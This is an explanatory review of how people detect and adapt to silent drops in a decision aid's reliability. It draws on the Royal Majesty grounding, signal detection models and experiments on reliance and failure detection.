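# How people respond when an AI decision aid gets worse without warning

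## What a decision aid is and how it can get worse unnoticed

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer, which a person may accept or reject. Radiologists use aids that mark suspicious areas on a scan, and ships' officers use aids that show the ship's position. Over time, people settle into a way of using an aid, often while it is working well. The aid can then get worse without warning, and users have to work this out from its mistakes.

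### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

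The ship took its position from a GPS receiver, which calculates a location from satellite signals. At 12:52, less than an hour after departure, the receiver lost the signal because its antenna cable had come loose from the connection. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and disappeared for good about two minutes later. The receiver then fell back on dead reckoning: it started from the last known position and estimated the ship's progress from compass heading and speed. The estimate took no account of the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship steadily to the west-southwest, so the display went on showing a ship on its planned track. This lasted a little over 33 hours. (The NTSB's own figure of "more than 34 hours" fits the time since departure.)

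The receiver signalled the change by chirping for one second and then showing the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers sat. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The autopilot had a louder alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position. After the failure, the receiver and the autopilot both calculated position from the same compass and speed data, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver.

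The crew had other cues. An independent radio system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with an error of at least 15 miles a few hours later, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. At about 18:45 he picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes.

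The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, so ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see them. The officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. He told the master that he had seen the next buoy, although he had not. He later testified that he said this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the officer again did nothing. A depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3.

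The officers had seen GPS trouble before, which they called "chopping". For a few minutes the signal degraded, the map on the radar screen jumped about, and the position alarm usually went off. In their experience, then, a GPS fault was easy to see, but on this voyage the map moved smoothly. The NTSB also thought that three and a half years of good service might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source of position.

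Research on complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, partly supports that reading. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which people monitored highly reliable systems less well, but adds that the effect may appear only when other tasks compete for attention. There are few such tasks on a quiet night watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) suggests instead that attention freed by automation drifts to thoughts unrelated to the task. Either account could fit the Royal Majesty, and the testimony does not show which is correct.

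### Terms

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The decision aid was a computer routine that gave its own verdict, "present" or "absent", which the student could follow or ignore.

A decision aid's reliability is the share of cases in which its recommendation is correct. The best version in the experiments was right on 90% of slides, or about 180 out of 200. A false alarm is a report of something that is absent, such as saying "present" for a photograph of empty ground. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, such as saying "absent" when a soldier is lying in the bushes.

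How far an alarm can be trusted depends on how rare the target is, as well as on how reliable the aid is. Suppose an aid screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have, and is 95% reliable for both the sick and the healthy. It flags 95 sick patients and 495 healthy ones, so about five out of six of its alarms are false.

Trust is the user's attitude towards the aid. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it more precisely as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A student who gives the soldier detector six out of seven on a questionnaire expresses trust. Reliance is what the user does with the advice. A student who follows the detector on 150 of 200 slides accepts three-quarters of its recommendations. Perceived reliability is the user's own estimate of how often the aid is correct,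 such as "about 80%".

Calibration is the match between the user's trust, estimate or reliance and the aid's true reliability. A student who believes that a 60% detector is right 90% of the time is poorly calibrated. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in the aid's capability. The distinction matters when quality changes, because someone who would rate a 90% aid and a 60% aid about the same may happen to be well calibrated at first but won't be once the aid gets worse.

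Silent degradation is a lasting fall in an aid's reliability that users are not told about and must infer from its errors. It would occur if the soldier detector were right on 90% of the first hundred slides and 60% of the second hundred, while the screen and instructions stayed the same. In the study by Dzindolet and colleagues, each student worked with a detector of constant reliability and knew how reliable it was, so the study did not test silent degradation.

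### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse." With a decision aid, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

Dzindolet and colleagues measured both. Students erred with a probability of 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The researchers took this as a sign that misuse was the more common error, whichever version of the detector the students had. These numbers should be interpreted with some caution because students saw each slide for less than a second and would have misjudged some without any aid.

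In companion experiments, the students answered before seeing the detector's verdict. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten randomly chosen slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Of those who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. A similar aid therefore led to misuse in one arrangement and disuse in the other, although a single choice at the end is a different measure from 200 separate judgements.

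According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the target is. In the screening example, a nurse who finds that five out of six alarms are false has some reason to stop responding, and will then ignore the true alarm as well.

An unannounced drop in an aid's reliability can lead to misuse even if the user's behavior doesn't change. Someone who accepts every recommendation from an aid that is right 95% of the time accepts wrong advice in 5 cases out of 100. If reliability falls to 80%, a user who still accepts every recommendation accepts wrong advice in 20.

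### How an aid gets worse

A sensor failed on the Royal Majesty when its cable came loose. The cable ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where a crew member could trip over it, and someone had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB could not establish what pulled it loose. The fault spread because two manufacturers had made different assumptions. The receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to check that mark, because they expected a receiver without satellites to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. The autopilot kept steering as designed, using the invalid data.

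An aid can also get worse when the cases change, even if every part of it still works. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) calls this distributional shift, a mismatch between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it receives in use. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts acute kidney injury produced more false positives as the condition became less common among patients. In another, a system for reading eye scans worked well with one make of scanner and poorly with another, until its developers added a step to even out the difference. Such systems can be poor at recognising that the context has changed, and can go on making confident predictions.

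The kidney case also shows a limit of the usual definition of reliability. If the disease in the earlier screening example becomes half as common, with 50 sick patients in 10,000, and the aid still errs on 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, it remains 95% reliable overall. But the share of its alarms that are correct falls from about 16% to about 9%. A hospital that tracked only overall reliability would not notice that the aid had become worse for the staff who answer its alarms.

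Updates can also make a decision aid worse. Challen and colleagues point out that medical systems need periodic retraining as knowledge and protocols change, but that very frequent updates can reinforce a system's own predictions. If a poor prognosis leads doctors to treat a patient less aggressively, the poor outcome enters the next round of training data as confirmation. The NTSB similarly warned in 1997 that someone might make inappropriate changes to the software of a ship's bridge system during its life. Even an update that improves an AI model on average may move its errors to cases that users had learned to leave to it.

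Finally, someone may tamper with the aid. An attacker who broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals can shift a ship's displayed position while the receiver still shows a normal fix. The attacker benefits from keeping the output plausible, so may deliberately avoid triggering the usual warning signs.

### A lasting drop, a single error and an open breakdown

Even a good decision aid makes mistakes, so one mistake is little evidence that the aid has changed. An aid that is right 95% of the time has about a one in four chance of making two or more errors in 20 cases. If its reliability falls to 90%, that chance rises to about 61%. Two errors in 20 cases are therefore only weak evidence that the aid has got worse, and a user who reacts strongly to every error will often abandon an aid that is as reliable as before.

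Users have to infer much less when a breakdown is obvious. The screen goes blank, an error message appears or, as with chopping, the map jumps around and an alarm sounds. The Royal Majesty's officers routinely dealt with chopping by switching the autopilot to a mode that held a selected course and waiting for the GPS to recover.

A severe failure can go unnoticed, though. Gouraud and colleagues describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 whose crew, absorbed by a red light in the cockpit, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and that the plane was slowly descending. The Royal Majesty's receiver had also lost its satellite signal completely, but the failure was silent because the receiver kept showing plausible positions in the same format and type size as before. The case is atypical of silent degradation in one respect, because the error grew mile by mile instead of appearing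 as a higher rate of wrong answers among right ones.

### Noticing, revising and changing

A silent drop raises three questions about users: whether they notice that the aid has changed (detection), whether they lower their estimate of how often it is right (perceived reliability), and whether they change how they treat its advice in a way that improves their decisions (adaptation).

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Imagine three pharmacists whose aid for spotting dangerous drug combinations fell from 95% to 80% reliability last month. Anna remarks that it has been making odd mistakes lately, but she blames a bad week, still thinks of it as a 95% aid and accepts its advice as before. Ben has not noticed any change, but recent mistakes have affected his impression of the aid. When a colleague asks him how reliable it is, he says 85%, where he once said 95%.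 He still accepts its advice as before. Carla thinks the aid is as good as ever, but a new assistant has given her more time, so she looks up more combinations herself and catches more of the aid's errors.

The second officer of the Royal Majesty showed a similar split. He knew he had not seen the buoy, but he thought the radar had perhaps missed it, and he remained confident in the displayed position. When the ship veered sharply at about 22:20, he was alarmed and immediately switched to manual steering without knowing the reason. He stopped relying on the autopilot before anyone aboard had found the GPS fault, which the master discovered only after the ship had run aground.

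Lee and See give a theoretical reason for keeping the questions separate. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, with other influences entering along the way. A user may distrust an aid but follow it for lack of time, or trust it but work by hand because switching it on takes too much effort. What a study can find therefore depends on what it measures. If an experiment recorded only how often people accepted advice, Carla would appear to have responded to the drop and Ben to have missed it. If it asked only for an estimate of the aid's accuracy, the results would be reversed.

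## The fixed rules people use with an aid

The harm from a drop in an aid's quality depends partly on how the user was already using its advice. A fixed decision rule is a policy for using advice, such as "always accept", that the user does not revise from case to case. Such a rule can work well for years with a good aid, but once the aid gets worse, a user who follows the rule can do worse than they would with no aid.

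### Three simple rules

People who always accept the advice are right exactly as often as the aid is, while the accuracy of people who always decide alone doesn't depend on the aid. People who know whether they or the aid is more accurate can consistently use the better of these two policies, a strategy that Bartlett and McCarley (2017) call "best decides" in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues point out in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* that misuse in a single case can be part of a sensible policy if the aid is more likely than the user to be right.

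Suppose a radiologist checking scans for tumours is right on 80% of them, her aid is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 scans, both are right on 72, both are wrong on 2, only the aid is right on 18, and only the radiologist is right on 8, so the aid is right in most of their disagreements. If the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, it alone is right on 12 scans and the radiologist alone on 32. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a breakdown of this kind to show that taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. Deferring to the aid in every disagreement is therefore a good policy for the radiologist until the aid's accuracy drops below her own.

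The radiologist could also accept the aid's advice only when she is unsure. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models this rule as a confidence threshold. A worker takes the AI's recommendation when their confidence in their own answer is below the threshold, and otherwise keeps that answer. If a question has two possible answers and the worker's errors are independent of the aid's, decisions are most accurate when the threshold equals the aid's reliability. For example, if the radiologist is 80% sure that a scan is clear and an aid that is 90% reliable reports a tumour, the odds are 18 to 8 that the aid is right. She should overrule it only when she is more than 90% sure.

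The threshold may have little to do with accuracy if others evaluate how the person uses the aid. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, a worker rejects some advice that would have improved their accuracy if evaluators penalise reliance on AI, and accepts some that makes them less accurate if evaluators reward it. A hospital's attitude to its software could therefore keep a doctor's threshold the same even when the software's accuracy changes.

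### The contingent cutoff model

In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin proposed a more precise account of how people combine an aid's output with their own judgement. It builds on signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the amount of evidence they require before giving a particular answer.

Scans with tumours look more suspicious to the radiologist on average than clear scans do, but some clear scans look more suspicious than some scans with tumours. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d' (pronounced "d prime"). A d' of 0 means she is guessing, and a d' of 5 means she is almost always right. Researchers calculate d' by converting her hit rate and false alarm rate to standard deviations and subtracting the second from the first. If she detects 80% of tumours and raises false alarms on 20% of clear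 scans, her d' is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68.

She answers "tumour" when her impression is stronger than her cutoff. If she has no aid, both answers are equally likely to be correct, and both errors are equally serious, the best cutoff is halfway between the two averages. With a lower cutoff, she catches more tumours but raises more false alarms.

In the contingent cutoff model, the aid gives its verdict first, and the person then uses a different cutoff for each verdict. A radiologist lowers her cutoff when the verdict is "tumour", so she accepts weaker signs, and raises it when the verdict is "clear". The verdict doesn't change her eyesight or skill, so her d' for the scan itself is the same with or without the aid.

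*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a technical supplement to a recent experiment, sets out where the best cutoffs lie. If both answers are equally likely and the aid is equally reliable for both, the best distance to move the cutoff from the halfway point is

ln(r/(1 − r)) / d'

where r is the aid's reliability and ln is the natural logarithm. A better aid calls for a larger shift and a more skilled person for a smaller one. With an aid that is right half the time, the best shift is zero, which amounts to ignoring it.

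The formula is equivalent to the rule "accept only when unsure". If her cutoff is optimal, the radiologist overrules an aid that is 90% accurate exactly when the scan makes her more than 90% sure of the opposite answer. If the aid is 60% accurate, she needs to be only more than 60% sure.

### A drop from 90% to 60%

For the radiologist with a d' of 1.68 and a 90% accurate aid, the best shift is ln(9)/1.68, or about 1.31 standard deviations. With this shift, she is right about 98% of the time when the aid is right, but only about 32% of the time when it is wrong, because she needs very strong evidence to overrule it. Her overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% plus 0.1 × 32%, or about 92%, which is higher than she or the aid could achieve alone.

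Now the aid's reliability falls to 60% and she keeps the same cutoffs. She is still right 98% of the time when the aid is right and 32% when it is wrong, but the aid is now wrong four times as often. Her accuracy falls to about 72%, 8 points lower than without the aid. With the best shift for a 60% aid, which is only about 0.24, she would be right about 81% of the time. Most of the benefit of adapting comes from ignoring the aid, since even the best use of a 60% aid adds only about a point to her accuracy alone.

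The table gives the same calculation for several rules, each of which the user leaves unchanged when the aid gets worse.

| Rule | Accuracy with a 90% aid | Accuracy after a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Always decide alone | 80% | 80% |
| Always accept | 90% | 60% |
| Toss a coin when the two disagree | 85% | 70% |
| Shift the cutoff by 1.31 | 92% | 72% |
| Shift the cutoff by half as much | 90% | 79% |

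If the radiologist uses the cutoffs suited to an aid that is right 90% of the time, she does better than she would alone as long as the aid is right more than about 72% of the time. The exact figures assume that she and the aid make errors independently. If the same blurred scans mislead both, the aid adds less than 12 points even when it is good.

### People shift too little

Bartlett and McCarley compared real users with the model in three experiments with about 36 participants each. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The true split was 52 to 48. They did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid, which they knew was right 93% of the time. After every trial they learned whether they had been correct.

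Participants were right on about 84% of images alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have scored 93% by accepting everything it reported. Their cutoffs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have (0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, when the best shift was 1.19). In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was on each trial, but participants did no better with this information. Bartlett reports in her doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), that presenting the evidence as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or words did not fix the problem either.

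People fall further short of the best possible use of an aid as the aid gets better. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley used aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's judgements. Yet people used the 60% aid almost as well as anyone could have, and used the better aids inefficiently. The best policy with the 60% aid is close to ignoring it, so people who tend to give advice too little weight can use it well without realising that it is poor.

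In *Leaving money on the table* (2025; journal issue June 2026), Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues tested the same idea with 127 participants. They varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty, with different people in each condition. Participants fell short of the best strategy in every condition, and fell furthest short with the most reliable aid and on the hardest task, where they most needed to depend on the aid. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their dependence enough when the aid is better or the task is harder.

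That finding is a reason to worry that users will not adjust to a silent drop in reliability. If people treat advice from a very good aid much as others treat advice from a mediocre one, their cutoffs may depend only loosely on the aid's reliability. But these experiments compared different people, each using an aid of constant reliability, so they cannot show how one person responds when the same aid changes.

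The mental process behind people's decisions is less clear. Bartlett and McCarley found that their data fitted just as well with a model in which people do not move their cutoff. Instead, they give way to the aid on a fixed proportion of the trials where they disagree with it, however confident they are, and that proportion differs from person to person. The researchers preferred the cutoff model because the alternative required the proportions to be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with no tendency common to everyone. They also pointed out that people move their cutoffs too little in other detection tasks, for example when the target becomes more common.

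Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested a mixture of two strategies. Their participants judged numerical readings that were easier or harder to interpret. In the best-fitting model, people choose at random on each trial between moving their cutoff slightly and deferring to the aid. "Fixed rule" is therefore an approximation, since a person with a stable mixture of habits may still treat two identical cases differently.

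Overall accuracy can hide these differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who received an AI's recommendations demanded less evidence than people who worked with another design, though the two groups were about equally accurate. A manager who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either design until the AI's recommendations got worse.

### When advice triggers the answer

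People who give way to the aid may not look at the case, as they would have to if they were moving their cutoff. Studies of simulated air traffic control have used response times to try to tell which of the two people are doing.

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues asked 24 people to judge whether pairs of aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions over two days, half of them with an aid that was right 90% of the time. On their own, participants were right in about 89% of cases. Their accuracy rose to 94% with correct advice and fell to 73% with wrong advice.

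The researchers modelled each decision as a race between two answers, "conflict" and "no conflict". Evidence for each builds up separately, and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. Advice can speed up the recommended answer, and strong enough advice could push it over the threshold before the person has taken in anything about the aircraft. Advice can also hold back the opposite answer. The person is then less likely to go against the aid, but still needs evidence from the screen to answer at all.

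The data fitted the account in which advice mainly suppresses the answer that contradicts it. This suggests participants kept making their own judgements, although they had a strong incentive to. Accepting wrong advice cost them nine times as much of their bonus as rejecting correct advice, and the instructions warned them that it would cost substantially more.

Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) applied a similar model to aids of different quality in *Automated decision aids*. People mostly treated a 75% accurate aid as an adviser. With a 95% accurate aid, they built up evidence directly from the advice, as if it were something they had seen on the screen. People who did this more also reported more trust in the aid. When people overruled wrong advice, they took longer than on similar decisions without an aid.

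Relying heavily on a 95% accurate aid makes sense while it stays that accurate. But people who have had the best aid may lose the most if it gets worse, because their own judgement has less influence on their answers. Neither experiment included a drop in accuracy, so this is an inference from how people used a stable aid.

### What happens with practice

People can arrive at a fixed rule gradually. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students two jobs in a simulated drone. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target and searched sets of four photographs for human figures. An aid labeled each set "danger" or "safe". The students could see only one job at a time, and switching between them took half a second, so checking the photographs meant leaving the circle to drift.

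The aid was right in 80 of 100 trials. Its "danger" reports were right 70% of the time and its "safe" reports 84%. Schuler and Yang did not give the students these figures but gave them feedback on their performance after every trial.

In the first 25 trials, students acted on 29% of the "danger" reports without looking at the photographs. In the last 25, they did so for 54%. For "safe" reports, the share rose from 44% to 65%. Few individual students were close to these final averages. The number who acted on more than 90% of "danger" reports without looking rose from 4 to 16, while the number who did so for fewer than 10% fell from 19 to 15. The number who almost always accepted "safe" reports without looking rose from 8 to 20.

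So most students ended up with something close to an all-or-nothing rule. Some of those who rarely acted on an alarm unchecked may have been looking at the photographs every time rather than rejecting the aid. Schuler and Yang also describe earlier work by Bliss, who found that people were much more likely to adopt an extreme rule when they could not check an alarm.

The students seem to have lost little by checking less. Their scores for finding figures stayed at about 100 points per quarter of the session, while their scores for the joystick task rose from 156 to 202. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because the share of time they spent on the joystick task rose only from 89% to 94%. Because the aid's quality stayed constant, most of them had little reason to go back to checking.

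### When it makes sense not to check

Checking takes time and attention, so a user who always accepts the aid's advice may be making a reasonable trade-off. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models of how people monitor machines, which assume that people decide what information to look at based on its expected value and the effort needed to get it. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants trying to identify a hostile ship took about 16 evidence-gathering steps with an aid and about 20 without one. They were also more accurate with the aid, so doing less of the work themselves did not hurt them overall.

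If the radiologist accepts every answer from an aid that is right 90% of the time, she is also right 90% of the time. If she examines every scan and uses the best cutoffs, she is right about 92% of the time. If each error costs $100, examining a scan saves about $1.80 on average. She could reasonably skip it if the time it takes costs more than that.

When the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, examining a scan and using the new best cutoffs raises her accuracy from 60% to 81%, so examining it is worth about $21. If she keeps her old cutoffs, it is still worth about $12. Checking is now sensible unless it is very expensive, but nothing shows her that she loses more by not checking than she did before. A user who accepts everything unchecked also never sees the scans the aid got wrong, and depends on someone else to discover the errors.

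*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) generalises this argument. It models a person who receives advice, correctly revises their beliefs, and then decides how much more information to gather. When there are only two states of the world, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", advice can never make this person's decisions less accurate on average, under a standard class of assumptions about the effort of gathering information. When there are more than two, advice can make even a perfectly rational person less accurate, because it leads them to stop looking too early. The radiologist faces only two states, so saving effort cannot by itself explain her accuracy of 72%. She must also be wrong about how good the aid is, or be slow to act on what she knows.

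The effort of checking also doesn't explain why people shift too little. The participants in the orange and blue experiments could have saved all their effort and been more accurate by copying the aid. Instead they made their own judgements and gave them too much weight.

An experiment with 181 recruiters shows a similar pattern. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked them to assess job applications with no AI or with an AI that was right 75% or 85% of the time. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application. On his reading of the results, they were right only about 74% of the time, although they would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Collins doubts some of the findings, partly because the recruiters read different descriptions of the two systems as well as different accuracy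 figures, but he is more confident about the effect on effort.

People can therefore put in less effort because they have an aid and still overrule it too often. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants tried less hard when the AI was confident, yet changed their answers less than its predictions warranted. The researchers attribute this weak response largely to people's overconfidence in their own information.

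### The benefit of under-using an aid

Overconfidence of this kind limits the loss of accuracy if the aid gets worse. In the earlier table, a radiologist who moves her cutoff half as far as she should is right about 90% of the time with a 90% aid, 2 points below the best possible. If the aid falls to 60% and she doesn't adjust, she is right about 79% of the time, while a colleague who used the good aid perfectly and doesn't adjust either is right 72% of the time. Over a long run of scans, she is right more often than her colleague if the aid is degraded for more than about 23% of them.

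Bartlett and McCarley observed shifts about half the size of the best one, so many users may have some of this protection without intending it. If the aid never gets worse, the smaller shift makes users less accurate, and Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found that under-use substantially reduced their participants' accuracy. Some users also have less protection than others. The 16 students in the drone experiment who had learned to act on nearly every alarm without looking would have had almost none.

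## Whether people notice that the aid has got worse

Even someone who wrote down every error an aid made could take weeks to be sure that it had got worse. The time needed depends on how reliable the aid was before and how far its reliability has fallen. Any judgement about how well people notice a drop has to take this delay into account.

### What an ideal observer could do

Suppose the radiologist's aid has been right on 90% of scans, and she wonders whether it has fallen to 80%. An error is twice as likely from an 80% aid as from a 90% aid, so each error doubles the odds that the aid has got worse. A correct answer is slightly less likely from the 80% aid, so each one multiplies the odds by 8/9, and it takes about six correct answers to cancel out one error.

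Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If p is the old error rate and q the new one, an error adds ln(q/p) to the evidence for a change. A correct answer adds ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is a negative number. Once the aid has got worse, its errors come at rate q, so each case adds on average

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

An observer who starts with even odds that the aid has got worse and wants odds of 100 to 1 needs log evidence of ln(100), or about 4.6. That takes about 4.6/D cases, where D is the average log evidence per case.

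| Fall in reliability | D | Cases needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 60% | 0.311 | 15 |
| 90% to 80% | 0.044 | 104 |
| 75% to 65% | 0.025 | 186 |
| 90% to 85% | 0.012 | 376 |

If the radiologist reads 20 scans a day, she could be confident within a day that the aid's accuracy had fallen to 60%. A fall to 80% would take her about a week to detect, and a fall to 85% nearly four working weeks. A 10-point fall takes longer to detect in an aid that starts at 75%, because a few more errors stand out less when the aid was already making many.

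These figures assume that the observer knows both error rates, starts counting when the aid changes and sees every error. The radiologist would have to learn the old rate from experience. Sixty scans from a 90% reliable aid typically contain between 4 and 8 errors, which is also consistent with an aid that is 87% or 93% reliable. She also wouldn't know when to start counting, and including months of good answers from before the fall would make the recent errors harder to notice. The figures are also averages, so a run of errors could convince her sooner and a run of correct answers could delay her.

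### An experiment with small silent drops

In *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* (2026), Tan, Xu and Ma tested whether people notice when an aid's reliability drops by 5 or 10 percentage points. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. Each worked through 12 scenarios, which began with a training phase, usually of 60 cases, in which the aid was right 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 cases, its reliability either stayed the same or was lower by one of those amounts. The aid's errors were false alarms in some scenarios and misses in others. Participants checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that there had been a lasting decline in the aid's reliability.

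The more the aid worsened, the sooner and more accurately participants reported it. Participants took longer to report a failure when the aid had started at 90% than when it had started at 75%, but their reports were more accurate.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed the same data to find out how large a loss had to be before people reported it. They recorded whether each participant had pressed the button by case 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 of each scenario, then fitted a logistic model in which the log-odds of having reported a failure rise in a straight line with the size of the loss. The height and slope of the line depend on the aid's initial reliability and the number of cases that have passed. The model also allows for differences in how readily people report.

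The coefficients give the following chances that a typical participant had reported a failure. The last column shows the odds that an ideal observer would reach, on average, after the same 100 cases.

| Initial reliability | Loss | Reported by case 20 | By case 60 | By case 100 | Ideal observer's odds of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | 2% | 14% | 31% | – |
| 75% | 5 points | 5% | 40% | 68% | 2 to 1 |
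| 75% | 10 points | 14% | 73% | 91% | 12 to 1 |
| 90% | None | 1% | 4% | 9% | – |
| 90% | 5 points | 3% | 28% | 55% | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 10 points | 14% | 79% | 94% | 85 to 1 |

These values come from a fitted curve, so the raw counts may differ somewhat. They show that people can notice an unannounced drop of 10 points, but only slowly. After 20 cases, only about one participant in seven had reported it.

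Participants in this experiment had advantages that most users lack. They knew that the aid might get worse, they had just learned how good it was, and they knew which cases to compare. Checking the aid was also their main task. A radiologist who has used the same software for two years and isn't looking for a fault would probably take longer to notice the same drop.

### Reports of a change that did not happen

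Detection rates mean little without the rate of false reports, because a user who reports a failure every week will eventually be right. In the scenarios where nothing had changed, the typical participant reported a failure 31% of the time with the 75% aid and 9% of the time with the 90% aid. Some of the correct reports in the other scenarios must therefore have been lucky.

The main result of the reanalysis concerns the detection threshold, which Tan and colleagues define as the loss at which half of reports have come in by a given case. After 100 cases, the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the aid that started at 90%. People were also much more likely to report a decline in the worse aid when there was none, so its lower threshold doesn't necessarily show that they were more sensitive to a real decline.

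The measure d' from signal detection theory separates people's ability to detect a drop in accuracy from their readiness to report one. Here it compares how often people reported a 5-point loss with how often they reported a loss that had not occurred. From the fitted values, d' is about 1.5 for the 90% aid and about 1.0 for the 75% aid, so people were better at telling a real drop from no drop when the aid had started out more accurate. They also made fewer reports of both kinds with that aid, which indicates a higher threshold for reporting a drop.

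Tan and colleagues suggest that high early reliability makes people strongly expect the aid to be right, so they attribute the first few errors to chance. That may be right, but the error rates alone could explain much of the same pattern. Five extra errors in 100 cases are easier to notice on top of 10 than on top of 25. An aid that stays 90% accurate also produces fewer runs of errors that people could mistake for a decline.

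The thresholds after 20 cases, 18.2 points for the 75% aid and 15.7 for the 90% aid, need more caution because they are extrapolations from an experiment in which the largest loss was 10 points. The model also treats the five checkpoints in each scenario as separate observations, which turns 720 scenarios into 3,600 data points. The checkpoints aren't independent, because someone who has pressed the button by case 40 has also pressed it by case 60. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the published confidence intervals.

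People varied widely in how readily they reported a failure. With an aid that stayed 75% accurate, a participant one standard deviation readier to report than the typical participant would have made a false report in about 75% of scenarios, compared with about 6% for a participant one standard deviation less ready than typical. If a hospital waits for staff to complain about an aid, the complaints it gets will depend heavily on which staff use it.

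Real drops were also common in this experiment. They occurred in eight of the 12 scenarios, so a participant who always reported a failure would have been right two-thirds of the time. Suppose instead that an aid handles 100 cases per period and loses 10 points in only 20 of every 1,000 periods. A user who performs like the typical participant with the 90% aid would report about 19 of those drops but also make about 88 false reports in the other 980 periods. Fewer than one in five reports would be correct, as with the alarms for a rare disease.

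### How close people come to the ideal observer

An ideal observer needs about 104 cases to be 100 to 1 confident that the aid's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, yet almost all participants had reported the fall by case 100. They did this by accepting weaker evidence, so a fair comparison has to give the ideal observer the same rate of false reports as the participants.

An observer who counted errors over 100 cases and reported a failure if there were at least 15 would make a false report about 7% of the time with an aid that stayed 90% accurate. The observer would detect a fall to 80% about 92% of the time and a fall to 85% about 54% of the time. Lowering the cutoff to 14 errors would raise these three rates to 12%, 95% and 65%. The typical participant did about as well as this observer, making false reports 9% of the time and detecting the fall to 80% 94% of the time and the fall to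 85% 55% of the time.

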